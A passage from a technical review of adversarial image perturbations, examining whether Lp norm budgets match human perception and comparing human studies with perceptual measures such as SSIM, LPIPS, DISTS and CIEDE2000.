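P2FA and M-Attack-V2 had similar RMS distortion, at roughly 27 dB, but participants flagged 88.5% of the P2FA images in Shaar and colleagues' study and 42% of the M-Attack-V2 images in Zhao and colleagues'. Part of the difference may be because four-fifths of the images in the first study were altered, compared with half in the second, and people who keep seeing altered images may become readier to report one. Participants in the first study also flagged more of the clean images (8.5%, compared with 2%). The sensitivity measure d′, which accounts for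 these false alarms, is still higher for P2FA (2.6, compared with 1.85), so the P2FA noise was probably easier to see as well.

### How the task changes the threshold

Putting the original next to the altered image should make differences easier to find, but how much it helps depends on the question participants are asked. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) proposes altering photographs of faces so that image generators can't learn to imitate the person. In its user study, participants saw 30 pairs of original and altered photographs at each budget. Their error rate was 65% at 4/255 and 39.2% at 8/255.

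The paper describes the 65% error rate at 4/255 as chance performance, but guessing which of two photographs is altered would give 50% errors. The figure makes more sense if participants had to say whether they saw a difference and mostly answered no. The error rate would then depend partly on how sure people want to be before they say yes, as it does with single images.

Forced choice largely avoids this problem, because participants have to pick an answer on every trial even when they feel unsure. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) used it to measure when people can detect a distortion. Five observers each judged 20 distortion strengths 15 times, and the threshold was the strength they detected 75% of the time. The threshold is in units of rated quality, so it can't be converted to L1 or L2.

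M-Attack-V2 at 8/255 would be almost exactly at the 75% threshold, given the 73% predicted above. The same images look safely hidden when judged by Zhao and colleagues' yes-or-no question, because 72.6% of them went unflagged. The 73% prediction is for people who see an altered picture next to an unrelated clean one. They would probably do better if they saw it next to its own original, because they could compare the two point by point.

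In Sen and colleagues' method, each participant decides what counts as "just noticeable", so a cautious person presses the key a few more times than an eager one. The pictures also change in small steps, which can make a gradual change easy to miss unless the participant goes back to the original. Both problems affect the absolute thresholds, including the 4 levels for the panda, but they can't easily explain the differences between kinds of change, because the same 42 people judged every kind with the same keys.

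Sen and colleagues point out that a real inspector may not have the original image. Their thresholds are therefore most relevant to someone comparing both versions for differences, such as a researcher checking whether a perturbation is indistinguishable. The single-image studies are closer to what happens when someone receives a photograph online. However, participants in all of these studies knew that some images might be altered, while a person receiving a photograph online usually has no reason to suspect an attack.

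Sen and colleagues' thresholds don't apply to a fixed viewing distance either. Participants used their own desktops, laptops or tablets, so the same 299-pixel photograph could cover very different visual angles.

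## Does a small norm guarantee that the image still shows the same thing?

A person can notice that someone has altered a photograph of a dog and still see a dog. Thresholds for noticing a change are therefore a poor guide to when a picture stops showing the same thing. A norm limit could allow visible changes and still be useful if it separated pictures of the dog from pictures of something else.

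Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, split this requirement into two conditions. The limit ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is necessary for similarity if every altered image that looks similar to the original falls within it. Otherwise, people would accept some attacks outside the limit as the same picture, and a model trained only on attacks inside it has no protection against them. The limit is sufficient if every altered image within it looks similar to the original. Otherwise, some images within it show something else, and training pushes the model to give them the original image's label.

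### Similar pictures outside the limit

An image can still show the same thing without the change having a small norm. Sharif and colleagues took two CIFAR-10 examples from earlier work, in which a slight shift and rotation made a network classify a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. People still see the dog and the horse, but the movement changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 coordinates. It produced an L2 distance of at least 15.83, which is about 32 times the usual budget of 0.5 and corresponds to an RMS change of 73 levels.

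Raising the limit to cover such cases doesn't work. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, put the typical L2 distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130, or 85 levels RMS. A limit of 73 levels would therefore come close to letting an attacker swap one photograph for another.

### Different pictures inside the limit

To test whether a small norm guarantees that two pictures show the same thing, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and ran separate studies for L0, L2 and L∞. Each participant labelled 25 small pictures by choosing from ten categories. Participants saw only one kind of picture (unaltered, attacked in the ordinary way, or altered to mislead people as well as the network), so nobody compared an altered picture with its original. If one group labels a picture a horse and another group labels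 its altered version a deer, the two versions don't show the same thing, even if the distance between them is small.

Of the participants, 99 took part in the L2 study, which used 100 CIFAR-10 images. Every altered image was at an L2 distance of exactly 6 from its original. The two kinds of altered image were made by nearly the same procedure, but the ordinary attack started from an image with a high SSIM to the original, while the attack on people started from an image at the same L2 distance with a low SSIM.

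| Images | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 4.31 |
| Ordinary attack | 89% | 4.37 |
| Built to mislead people too | 57% | 2.97 |

The drop from 93% to 89% was not statistically significant, but the drop to 57% was. So at an L2 of 6, people can recognise images almost as well as the originals or get them wrong nearly half the time. The low confidence suggests that many of the misleading images had become hard to make out, rather than clearly showing something else. The 89% may overstate how recognisable images remain after ordinary attacks, since most of these don't start from a high-SSIM image.

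People's accuracy can fall below 57% within an L2 limit of 6. The L∞ study, also on CIFAR-10, used a limit of 0.1, which keeps L2 below 5.6, so all its altered images would also have met the L2 limit. People's accuracy was 91% on the originals, 79% on ordinary attacks and 36% on the images built to mislead. The people and the 100 pictures were different from those behind the 57% figure.

Sharif and colleagues called their ordinary attack images "imperceptible" and concluded that 6 is a reasonable bound for L2 attacks. That bound is reasonable only for recognition. An L2 of 6 on a CIFAR-10 image is 28 levels RMS, a PSNR of 19.3 dB and twelve times the usual budget, so the change is plainly visible. The median participant in Sen and colleagues' experiment saw attack noise on the macaw at 2 levels RMS. The pictures and screens differed, but not by enough to explain a factor of 14. People can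 still recognize an image when the distortion is far above the level at which they notice it, at least if the distortion wasn't designed to prevent recognition.

The same figure limits what the study proves about lower thresholds. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that fooling people may be impossible at those thresholds, though ordinary attacks might fail too.

### Perturbations that change the correct label

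A picture that turns into something else inside the limit creates a problem for models that resist attacks. Such a model keeps its answer when it ought to change it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, and Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call these pictures invariance-based adversarial examples. Write O(x) for the label that people give to x. An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer and leaves O(x) alone. An invariance-based one satisfies

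C(x + δ) = C(x), O(x + δ) ≠ O(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A simple case is an MNIST classifier that turns pixels below 0.5 black and pixels above 0.5 white before classifying the digit. Small changes rarely push a pixel across 0.5, so the classifier is very robust in L∞. Jacobsen and colleagues showed that a 1 and a picture that people read as a 4 can become identical after this step, because the extra strokes are a visible grey that the thresholding removes.

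Their general method doesn't depend on any particular model. For each test digit, it tries small shifts and rotations of training digits from other classes and picks the closest match in the chosen norm. It then alters the test digit to resemble that match. For L0, it also divides the difference into clusters of pixels, roughly strokes, and applies only as many as needed.

Tramèr and colleagues asked 40 people to label the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. They counted an image as a success if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. The L0 version succeeded on 55 of 100 images, with an average of 25.9 pixels changed in each success. No pixel can change by more than 1, so the average L1 distortion of those successes was at most about 26. Goodfellow's noisy 4 was still a 4 at an L1 distortion of 116, so any L1 limit high enough to allow that noise would also allow changes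 that turn one digit into another.

The automatic L∞ version succeeded on 21% of images at a limit of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. A researcher's hand edits succeeded on 26% and 88% at the same limits. These results weaken Goodfellow's case for L∞ on MNIST, which rested on his finding that no two different digits were closer than 0.76. People can read an altered 4 as a 9 before it matches any existing 9. An image halfway between two digits that are 0.76 apart is only 0.38 from each, and people may read it as either.

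One of the models that Tramèr and colleagues tested came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test digits, no perturbation of up to 0.4 in L∞ would change its correct answer. On the 100 automatically generated examples at that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 examples made by hand, agreement was 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, and that answer is wrong for many of these images because the perturbation changed what people see in them.

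Training against larger perturbations made the problem worse. On the successful L0 examples, an undefended network's labels matched people's 80% of the time, compared with 27% for a network trained with an L2 budget of 2. Those examples exceed the L2 network's budget, so its errors don't violate the robustness it was trained for, but they show that the insensitivity extends beyond that budget. Tramèr and colleagues also trained models with L1 budgets from 0 to 15, and the match with people's labels on the L0 examples fell as the budget rose. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training of L∞ models improved the match, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended model.

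### Could a better distance avoid this?

Let ε* be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the correct label of an image x. If a model resists perturbations only up to some ε below ε*, it may still fail on larger ones that don't change the correct label, such as a slight shift. If ε is above ε*, a model that gives every image within ε of x the same label as x will mislabel at least one of them. An ε can avoid both problems only if every image with the same label as x is closer to x than every image with a different label.

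Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance with this property is as hard as solving the classification task. Anyone who had such a distance could label a picture by measuring how far it is from one known example of each class and choosing the nearest. The proof rules out an easy replacement for L2 that never makes this kind of mistake, but it allows for one that makes fewer mistakes, or for a budget small enough that they are rare.

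### Photographs

For L2, Tramèr and colleagues relied on two edited ImageNet photographs. One replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, at an L2 distance of 19 from the original, and the other replaces a hermit crab with a strawberry, at a distance of 22. Beside each they placed the original with random noise of the same L2 added, which leaves the animal easy to recognise. They call this noise imperceptible, but that is doubtful if the photographs have the usual 224 by 224 pixels, because an L2 of 19 would then be an RMS change of 12 levels.

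They point out that the same thing will happen in any collection of pictures with small objects, because covering a small object adds little L2 distortion. How small the object must be depends on the distortion limit. If the new object differs from what it covers by 0.3 in every coordinate, replacing n pixels takes an L2 of 0.3·√(3n) and an L1 of 0.9n. An L2 of 19 is then enough to replace a square of about 37 by 37 pixels. The common L2 limit of 3.0 is enough for about 6 by 6, and an L1 of 255 for about 17 by 17. On CIFAR-10, an L2 of 0.5 is enough for a single pixel, and an L1 of 12 for 13 pixels. Few correct labels depend on an area that small.

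An attacker can also change what people see without pasting in an object. Gaziv and colleagues perturbed 224-by-224-pixel photographs at L2 budgets of up to 50, with most of their results at 30 or below. In total, 119 people saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose which of nine kinds of animal described each one best. An L2 of 30 is 20 levels RMS, ten times the common budget of 3.0. Random noise of that size doesn't generally stop people from recognising the object.

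Perturbations that the researchers made by attacking an ordinary network hardly changed people's answers. When they instead attacked a network trained to resist L2 attacks of up to 3.0, about 90% of answers at a budget of 30 no longer matched the original category. They could also steer people toward a chosen category, which people picked 60% of the time at the same budget, against 11% for guessing. Blending in a photograph of the chosen category had almost no effect.

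Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the brief display doesn't seem to be the main cause. More likely, an attack on a resistant network has to add features that people also use, such as the outline of another animal's head. If so, the people weren't mistaken, because the picture had come to look like the other animal. These are then further cases where the perturbation changes the correct label, at an L2 where an ordinary attack or random noise doesn't change what people see.

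### Changed labels at a standard budget

The experiments so far used larger budgets than most robustness tests do. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 in L∞. Their best model classified 73.71% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a record at the time. Three members of the team then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the model got wrong, and afterwards the clean versions. OpenAI's GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

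The researchers called an image valid if at least two of these four labellers chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers made the same wrong choice as the network. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

Assuming people would label the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the ceiling of about 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues had predicted for ever larger models with perfect training data, and they concluded that full robustness at this budget is impossible.

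The attack accounts for only part of the missing 9.5 points. The three raters averaged about 64% accuracy on the attacked images that fooled the model, but they also made errors on the clean versions, because the images are tiny and some are hard to identify. According to the paper, their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, so the attack itself accounts for roughly 6 points. The raters also knew the purpose of the study, and three people are too few to settle the exact figure. Still, accuracy fell by at least 21% for each of them, so the attack clearly changed or destroyed what some images showed.

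Removing the invalid images raised the model's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. This correction matters more as models improve, because they fail on fewer of the images that people still read correctly, so images whose label is no longer right make up a larger share of their failures. Gaziv and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the attacks that changed people's answers were those on robust networks.

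These figures don't apply to the usual L1 and L2 budgets. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows distortion of up to 3.5 times the usual L2 budget and 8 times the usual L1 budget. Label changes are probably much rarer at an L2 limit of 0.5, but neither Sharif and colleagues nor Bartoldson and colleagues tested people at that limit.

### The norm limit as a test case

Not all researchers who use norm limits claim that the limits match human vision. Gilmer and colleagues, who mostly argue against such limits as tests of security, explain that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended them as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that a solution would also work on harder problems. Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, adds in a footnote that research on small perturbations can be useful basic research when it exposes shortcomings of deep networks. Jacobsen and colleagues,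 despite their criticism, call robustness within a norm limit "a useful benchmark task".

This reply works well for attacks. To show that a classifier has a fault, an attacker needs only one picture that still plainly shows a horse but that the classifier calls a truck, and anyone can check the picture by looking at it. It doesn't matter whether other pictures at the same L2 distance show horses, or whether other harmless changes have a large norm. Sharif and colleagues themselves warned readers not to conclude that the adversarial examples in earlier papers were perceptible.

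The reply works less well for defences, because a claim of robustness covers every image within the limit. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes "necessary but not sufficient" for robustness in general. They are right as long as ε is below ε*. Above ε*, a model with a perfect score would give wrong answers, as the certified MNIST model did. So although the reply doesn't need a small norm to be necessary for similarity, a defence needs it to be nearly sufficient at the chosen limit.

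A norm limit can also serve as a precise claim that others can test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) proposes that if a defence is claimed to resist attacks with an L2 distortion of up to 1.5, only an attack within that limit disproves the claim. A successful attack in another norm falls outside the claim, though it shows that the defence may have limited practical value. This rule keeps comparisons fair, but it doesn't make 1.5 a meaningful number for human viewers.

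*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends norm limits more directly. It argues that robustness within a norm is the basis for other kinds of robustness, that it gives models other desirable properties, and that nobody can formalise similarity of meaning. Tramèr and colleagues' proof supports the last point, but they concluded from it that pursuing robustness within a norm may be a futile way to seek general robustness. The 2023 paper also describes the objection that norm limits assume an attacker who is both too weak, since real attackers don't keep to small changes, and too strong, since few can set every pixel exactly as they like.

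Researchers disagree about whether progress on the toy problem helps with anything else. Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the best solutions mostly optimised the norm score directly and seemed not to generalise. They tried two crude attacks that left the digits readable on the strongest MNIST defence of the time, which was built for L∞ changes of up to 0.3. Altering only the background around each digit reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%. Drawing random lines across the image caused an error after a median of six attempts. In 2020, Croce and colleagues listed studies in which training within a norm had helped models handle perturbations not used in training and transfer to new tasks.

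Borji would drop the norm limit and allow any change that doesn't alter the correct label, including rotation, blur and visible noise. He would plot a model's accuracy as each kind of change grows stronger, and prefer the model whose accuracy stays high the longest. His definition fits what people mean by "the same thing" better than any norm does. But it requires researchers to determine the correct label for every altered picture, which they don't have to do when they limit the norm.

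## Do SSIM, LPIPS and colour distances track visible loss better?

Most researchers who distrust pixel norms take a milder position than Borji and look for a better distance that a computer can still calculate for every candidate image. Papers on attacks often use SSIM and LPIPS, and sometimes DISTS or the CIEDE2000 colour difference. Each addresses a different weakness of L1 and L2.

### How the measures work

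SSIM slides a small window over both images and compares the two patches at each position. It uses their mean values (μ₁ and μ₂), their standard deviations (σ₁ and σ₂) and their covariance σ₁₂, which is high when the same pixels are bright in both:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)].

The constants are normally c₁ = 0.0001 and c₂ = 0.0009 on the 0-to-1 scale, and they keep the result stable in dark or flat patches. The score for the whole image is the average over all positions.

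Suppose an attack moves every pixel up or down by 8 levels at random. L1 and L2 are the same in a flat patch and a textured one, but SSIM falls to about 0.48 in the flat patch and only to about 0.96 in a textured patch with a standard deviation of 0.1. SSIM therefore roughly accounts for masking. It also barely changes with brightness, as the brightened photograph of the boat showed.

*Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) gives one MNIST example, chosen as an illustration, in which SSIM separates two images that the norms cannot. An elastic-net attack and an attack that minimises SSIM loss altered the same digit by almost identical amounts, with an L1 of 10.95 and 10.88, an L2 of 2.69 and 2.67, an L∞ of 1.0 and 0.99, and an effective support of about 17 coordinates for both. The elastic-net version was unrecognisable and had an SSIM of 0.39, while the other was easy to read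 and had an SSIM of 0.58.

LPIPS, which Richard Zhang, Phillip Isola and colleagues introduced in 2018, runs both images through a neural network trained to classify photographs. At each location, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called features, that respond to edges, textures and larger shapes. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, takes the squared difference between the two images' lists, averages it over locations and adds up the results from all layers. If a location's two features change from (3, 4) to (6, 8), both lists scale to (0.6, 0.8) and the difference is 0. If they change to (4, 3), the squared difference is 0.08. Because the features depend on patterns of pixels, LPIPS gives a different value when the same pixel changes are made in other places or to another picture.

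The original LPIPS also weights the features to match human judgements of similarity. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, left out these weights and took the square root of the total, so their values aren't on the usual LPIPS scale.

DISTS (Ding and colleagues, 2020) also uses network features, but compares them with formulas like those in SSIM. For each feature, it measures texture similarity from the two images' averages over the whole image, and structure similarity from the covariance between them. The DISTS score is 1 minus a weighted sum of these similarities. Replacing a patch of grass with another patch of the same grass changes nearly every pixel but hardly affects the feature averages, so DISTS is less sensitive to the change than L1, L2 or SSIM.

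CIEDE2000 deals with the equal weight that L1 and L2 give to red, green and blue. It starts from CIELAB, which Vu and colleagues describe as perceptually uniform, meaning that equal distances in it should look equally large. This is only approximately true, and CIEDE2000 corrects for the departures. For two colours that differ by ΔL in lightness, ΔC in vividness (chroma) and ΔH in hue, the difference is

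ΔE = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R·(ΔC/S_C)(ΔH/S_H)].

The divisors S depend on the colours. For example, S_C is 1 + 0.045C, where C is the average chroma, so a given change in chroma counts for less between vivid colours than between greys. R is a correction that matters mainly for blues.

Raising all three values of a mid-grey pixel by 8 levels gives a CIEDE2000 difference (ΔE) of about 3.0. Raising only the blue value by 8 levels gives about 4.5 because it tints the grey, even though the L2 distance is smaller by a factor of √3. Rating the tint as the larger change is plausible for large uniform patches, like the samples behind the formula, but less so for pixel-sized noise, because the eye blends fine colour detail. CIEDE2000 compares one pair of colours at a time, so its average over an image doesn't account for masking or for where the changes are.

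### How well the scores match people's ratings

For *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues cropped 12 ImageNet photographs to 299 by 299 pixels and ran six attacks on each at five strengths, producing 360 attacked images. In a laboratory, 18 people saw each attacked image beside its original and graded the distortion from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The researchers compared the average grades with 15 quality measures and three norms. They didn't test L1, LPIPS, DISTS or CIEDE2000.

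The table shows some of the results. The linear correlation is calculated after fitting a curve that converts each measure's values into grades, and the rank correlation uses only the order of the images. MAD (most apparent distortion), which performed best, models masking for faint distortions and compares overall appearance for strong ones.

| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation | Typical error (grades) |
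|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.28 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 | 0.36 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 | 0.42 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 | 0.53 |
| L0 | 0.885 | 0.915 | 0.61 |
| L∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 | 1.12 |

Fezza and colleagues concluded that the norms are unsuitable for measuring visible change, but their data support this for L∞ and not for L2. Since all the images were the same size, PSNR and L2 must rank them in the same order, and this ranking matched people's grades better than SSIM's did. Only MAD had a higher rank correlation. L2's linear correlation was lower only because the fitted curve suited its raw values less well, and it was still higher than that of seven of the 15 quality measures.

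The choice of images favoured L2, because all six attacks add gradient-based noise, at strengths ranging from invisible to very annoying. Any measure that rises steadily with the amount of noise will put most such images in the right order.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested a wider mix of changes, using seven types of attack at several strengths each, including ones that bend the image or shift its colours. People on Amazon Mechanical Turk briefly saw an original and its attacked version, one after the other, and judged whether the two were the same. LPIPS computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier, had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people saw a difference. This is better evidence for LPIPS than Fezza and colleagues' results are for SSIM, because a measure has to treat noise, bending and recolouring consistently to do well. But the correlation is between averages for each attack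 and strength, which hide the differences between individual photographs, so it is little evidence that LPIPS can predict which images in a set will look altered.

*SCOOTER* (2025) compared 15 measures with people's ratings of individual images and found much weaker agreement. It covered unrestricted attacks, which may recolour a picture or rebuild parts of it with an image generator. Scores from TOPIQ, a learned quality measure, matched the ratings most consistently, but their rank correlation rarely exceeded 0.3 and peaked at 0.459. For cAdv, one of the colour attacks, it was −0.057. Some other measures were also negatively correlated with the ratings.

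Part of the gap between 0.94 and 0.3 comes from the design. *SCOOTER* calculates correlations within each attack, where the distortions probably vary less in strength than in Fezza and colleagues' set. The grades in that set had a standard deviation of about 1.3. If the grades predicted from PSNR had had a standard deviation of only 0.2, the same typical error of 0.36 would have given a correlation of about 0.5 instead of 0.96. The *SCOOTER* participants also rated how real an image looked rather than how much it differed from the original, and a recoloured car can look entirely real even though its colour has changed.

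Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) collected no human ratings for *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, though the paper is sometimes grouped with these studies. They used LPIPS and SSIM to score attacks on CIFAR-10 that add noise and slightly bend the image. A model trained on both kinds of change had 36.09% accuracy against noise of up to 8 levels. Letting each pixel also move by up to 0.4 of a pixel's width lowered accuracy to 22.81%, and both scores improved slightly. LPIPS and SSIM ranked all six combinations in the same order, which Jordan and colleagues took as a sign that the result doesn't depend on the measure. This doesn't show that people would agree, because both measures could be wrong in the same way.

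### Why Sen and colleagues found the opposite

In Sen and colleagues' experiment, the pixel 3-norm fitted people's thresholds for seeing a change better than SSIM or distances between network features did. Much of the difference between these results and Fezza and colleagues' comes from the task. Fezza and colleagues asked people to grade changes of very different strengths, so a measure could do well by scoring strong noise as worse than weak noise. Sen and colleagues compared changes that people could only just see, so a good measure had to give them all the same value.

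Sen and colleagues also used different changes, many of them confined to a few pixels. SSIM and LPIPS dilute such changes by averaging over locations. In a 299-by-299-pixel image, one altered pixel falls inside at most 121 of the more than 80,000 11-by-11 windows that SSIM usually uses. Even if SSIM dropped to zero in all 121, the average would fall by only about 0.0015. A black dot in a clear sky could be obvious to a viewer and still leave SSIM above 0.998. A 3-norm dilutes the dot less because it gives extra weight to large changes.

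The results are therefore compatible. SSIM and LPIPS account for texture and patterns, but neither has a good rule for combining a few large local errors with many small ones. Sen and colleagues' comparison included only three photographs, so it doesn't show that the 3-norm would also perform best on the bending and recolouring attacks in Laidlaw and colleagues' study. It probably wouldn't, because pixel norms greatly overstate how visible slight movements are.

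*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that LPIPS also has trouble with very faint changes, where it captured masking and the effect of background brightness less well than older, hand-built models of vision. In one example, noise limited to 4 levels was visible in flat areas such as sea and sky. Perturbations shaped by a hand-built model were very hard to notice, even though their largest change averaged 14.5 levels and their PSNR averaged 43.8 dB, because the model had put them mostly in textured areas. These are the researcher's own observations, not results from a viewing test.

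### When the measures disagree

SSIM reacts strongly to small shifts. If a picture contains stripes two pixels wide, moving it sideways by one pixel makes the covariance between the old and new patches nearly zero. SSIM then falls from 1 to almost 0, although a viewer would hardly notice the shift. LPIPS is less sensitive to small shifts because the layers of its network combine information from larger and larger areas.

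LPIPS can also separate patterns that have nearly the same SSIM. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) compares perturbations that stop face recognition systems from learning from a person's photographs. At a budget of 8/255, two methods had almost the same PSNR (32.9 and 32.7 dB) and SSIM (0.912 and 0.917), but their LPIPS scores were 0.104 and 0.161. The method with the lower LPIPS adds fine grain, while the other adds coarser patterns that survive resizing. People are usually more sensitive to coarse patterns, so the LPIPS ranking may match what people would see, though no observers compared the two methods.

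LPIPS is less convincing on compression. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that JPEG compression had lower LPIPS values than the attacks under study, despite introducing significant artefacts. *Adversarial Embedding* (2019), which uses attacks to hide messages in images, reports the opposite. On 154 images, the attack and JPEG compression at 75% quality had similar SSIM losses (6.02% and 6.65%), but JPEG's LPIPS was about three times as high (1.05% against 0.33%). Whether an attack scores as milder than compression therefore depends on the measure, the attack and the compression setting.

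Some papers now report several measures for this reason. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, used nine, including PSNR, LPIPS and DISTS, because they considered no single one adequate. For one modified attack, every measure they report improved, with LPIPS falling by 31% and a multi-scale version of SSIM rising by 3%. These percentages can't be compared as amounts of visible improvement, because each measure has its own scale.

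### Attacks on the measures themselves

*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) tested whether small perturbations could change how a measure ranks two distorted versions of an image by their similarity to the reference. The attacks tried to reverse the ranking without making a visible change. Two of them reversed LPIPS's ranking in 64% and 78% of samples when it used AlexNet, and in 77% and 88% when it used VGG, another classifier. A third attack, which alters isolated pixels, reversed LPIPS's ranking in 82% of samples with AlexNet and 66% with VGG, but reversed SSIM's in only 18%. L2 and DISTS were also vulnerable to attacks. Rankings were easier to reverse when they already differed from people's rankings.

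This matters most when an attacker uses the measure as a limit. Laidlaw and colleagues built attacks that cause as much damage as possible within an LPIPS budget. For a small step, they approximate the features' response to pixel changes with a matrix J, and if g is the gradient of the loss, the best step is proportional to

(JᵀJ)⁻¹g.

Under L2, the best step is proportional to the gradient g. If each pixel value affected only its own feature, the best step under LPIPS would divide each pixel value's gradient by the square of its feature's sensitivity. A pixel value with twice the sensitivity would then get a quarter of the change for the same gradient. If the network's sensitivity matches that of human vision, this hides the perturbation from people. Where the two differ, the attack puts more of the change where LPIPS is less sensitive, including places where people can see it.

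The strongest attack in the study reduced the accuracy of the most robust classifier tested to 2.4% on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. However, a model trained on LPIPS-limited attacks kept 32.5% accuracy when it had to withstand five other types of attack, compared with 12.3% for training on L2 attacks and 0.5% for L∞. An imperfect measure can therefore still improve training, because it exposes the model to a wider variety of changes than a pixel norm does.

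Researchers have tried to make learned measures harder to manipulate. R-LPIPS (Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2023) trains LPIPS on both attacked and ordinary images. LipSim, from the same year, restricts the network so that there is a provable limit on how much a small L2 change can alter the measured distance. Neither has replaced the original in reports on attacks. Dai and colleagues' nine measures include ordinary LPIPS but no robust version, and the 2025 and 2026 papers discussed below also use ordinary LPIPS. Training makes the robust versions less responsive to small perturbations, which is a drawback here because a measure of visible loss has to respond to the small perturbations that people can see.

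### What an LPIPS or SSIM score means

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) measured an average LPIPS of 0.067 for perturbations of up to 8/255 on photographs given to models that answer questions about pictures. That number means little without a comparison, so they then scored two harmless edits.

| Change | LPIPS | SSIM |
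|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression at 95% quality | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Perturbation of up to 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop, then resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The attack's LPIPS distance from the original is about 11 times that of near-lossless JPEG and slightly less than the crop's. The attack is much closer to the original than the crop is by SSIM, mainly because the crop's small movement lowers SSIM so much. Khanmohammadi and colleagues called the perturbation small and said it was perceptible on close inspection in a minority of images. They did not claim it was invisible.

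The crop is a weak reference for visible noise. People accept a crop because it adds no grain or blotches, even if they would notice the shift when flipping between the two versions. A perturbation with the same LPIPS might add visible grain to the sky. JPEG compression is more like the attack, since it also adds small errors without moving the picture. Random noise with the same L2 as the attack would be a useful third reference, because it would show whether the attack's pattern makes the image look worse than random noise does.

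The ratio of 11 also overstates the difference, because ordinary LPIPS adds up squared feature differences and so, for small perturbations, rises roughly with the square of their size. In *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026), a fourfold increase in the budget, from 2/255 to 8/255, raised the range of median LPIPS scores from 0.005–0.008 to 0.077–0.137, which is about 16-fold, as expected. An LPIPS 11 times as high as JPEG's therefore corresponds to a feature difference only about 3.3 times as large.

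*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports scores at three perturbation budgets for a large set of real and AI-generated images, altered to fool detectors of generated images. The next table combines its averages with those of Khanmohammadi and colleagues, the ranges of medians from *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, and a result from *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), where the perturbation also had to stay within an LPIPS limit.

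| L∞ budget | Source | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | *Beyond User-Side Defenses* | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| 2/255 | *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* | 0.005–0.008 | 0.978–0.985 |
| 8/255 | Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| 8/255 | *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* | 0.077–0.137 | 0.80–0.85 |
| 8/255 | RAID | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | RAID | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | RAID | 0.40 | 0.47 |

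At 2/255, the LPIPS scores are close to the 0.006 scored by near-lossless JPEG. At 8/255 they are at least 11 times as high, and by 16/255 the average is more than three times the score for the two-pixel crop. Eddoubi and colleagues do not call any of their perturbations imperceptible. They state that a low score supports a claim of low measured distortion but not of invisibility.

The averages also hide large differences between images. In RAID, the standard deviation of LPIPS at 8/255 is 0.07, nearly as large as the mean of 0.09. Khanmohammadi and colleagues' highest score was 0.385, close to RAID's average at four times the budget. To tell whether an attack ever visibly damages a picture, readers need the worst scores and preferably the pictures themselves.

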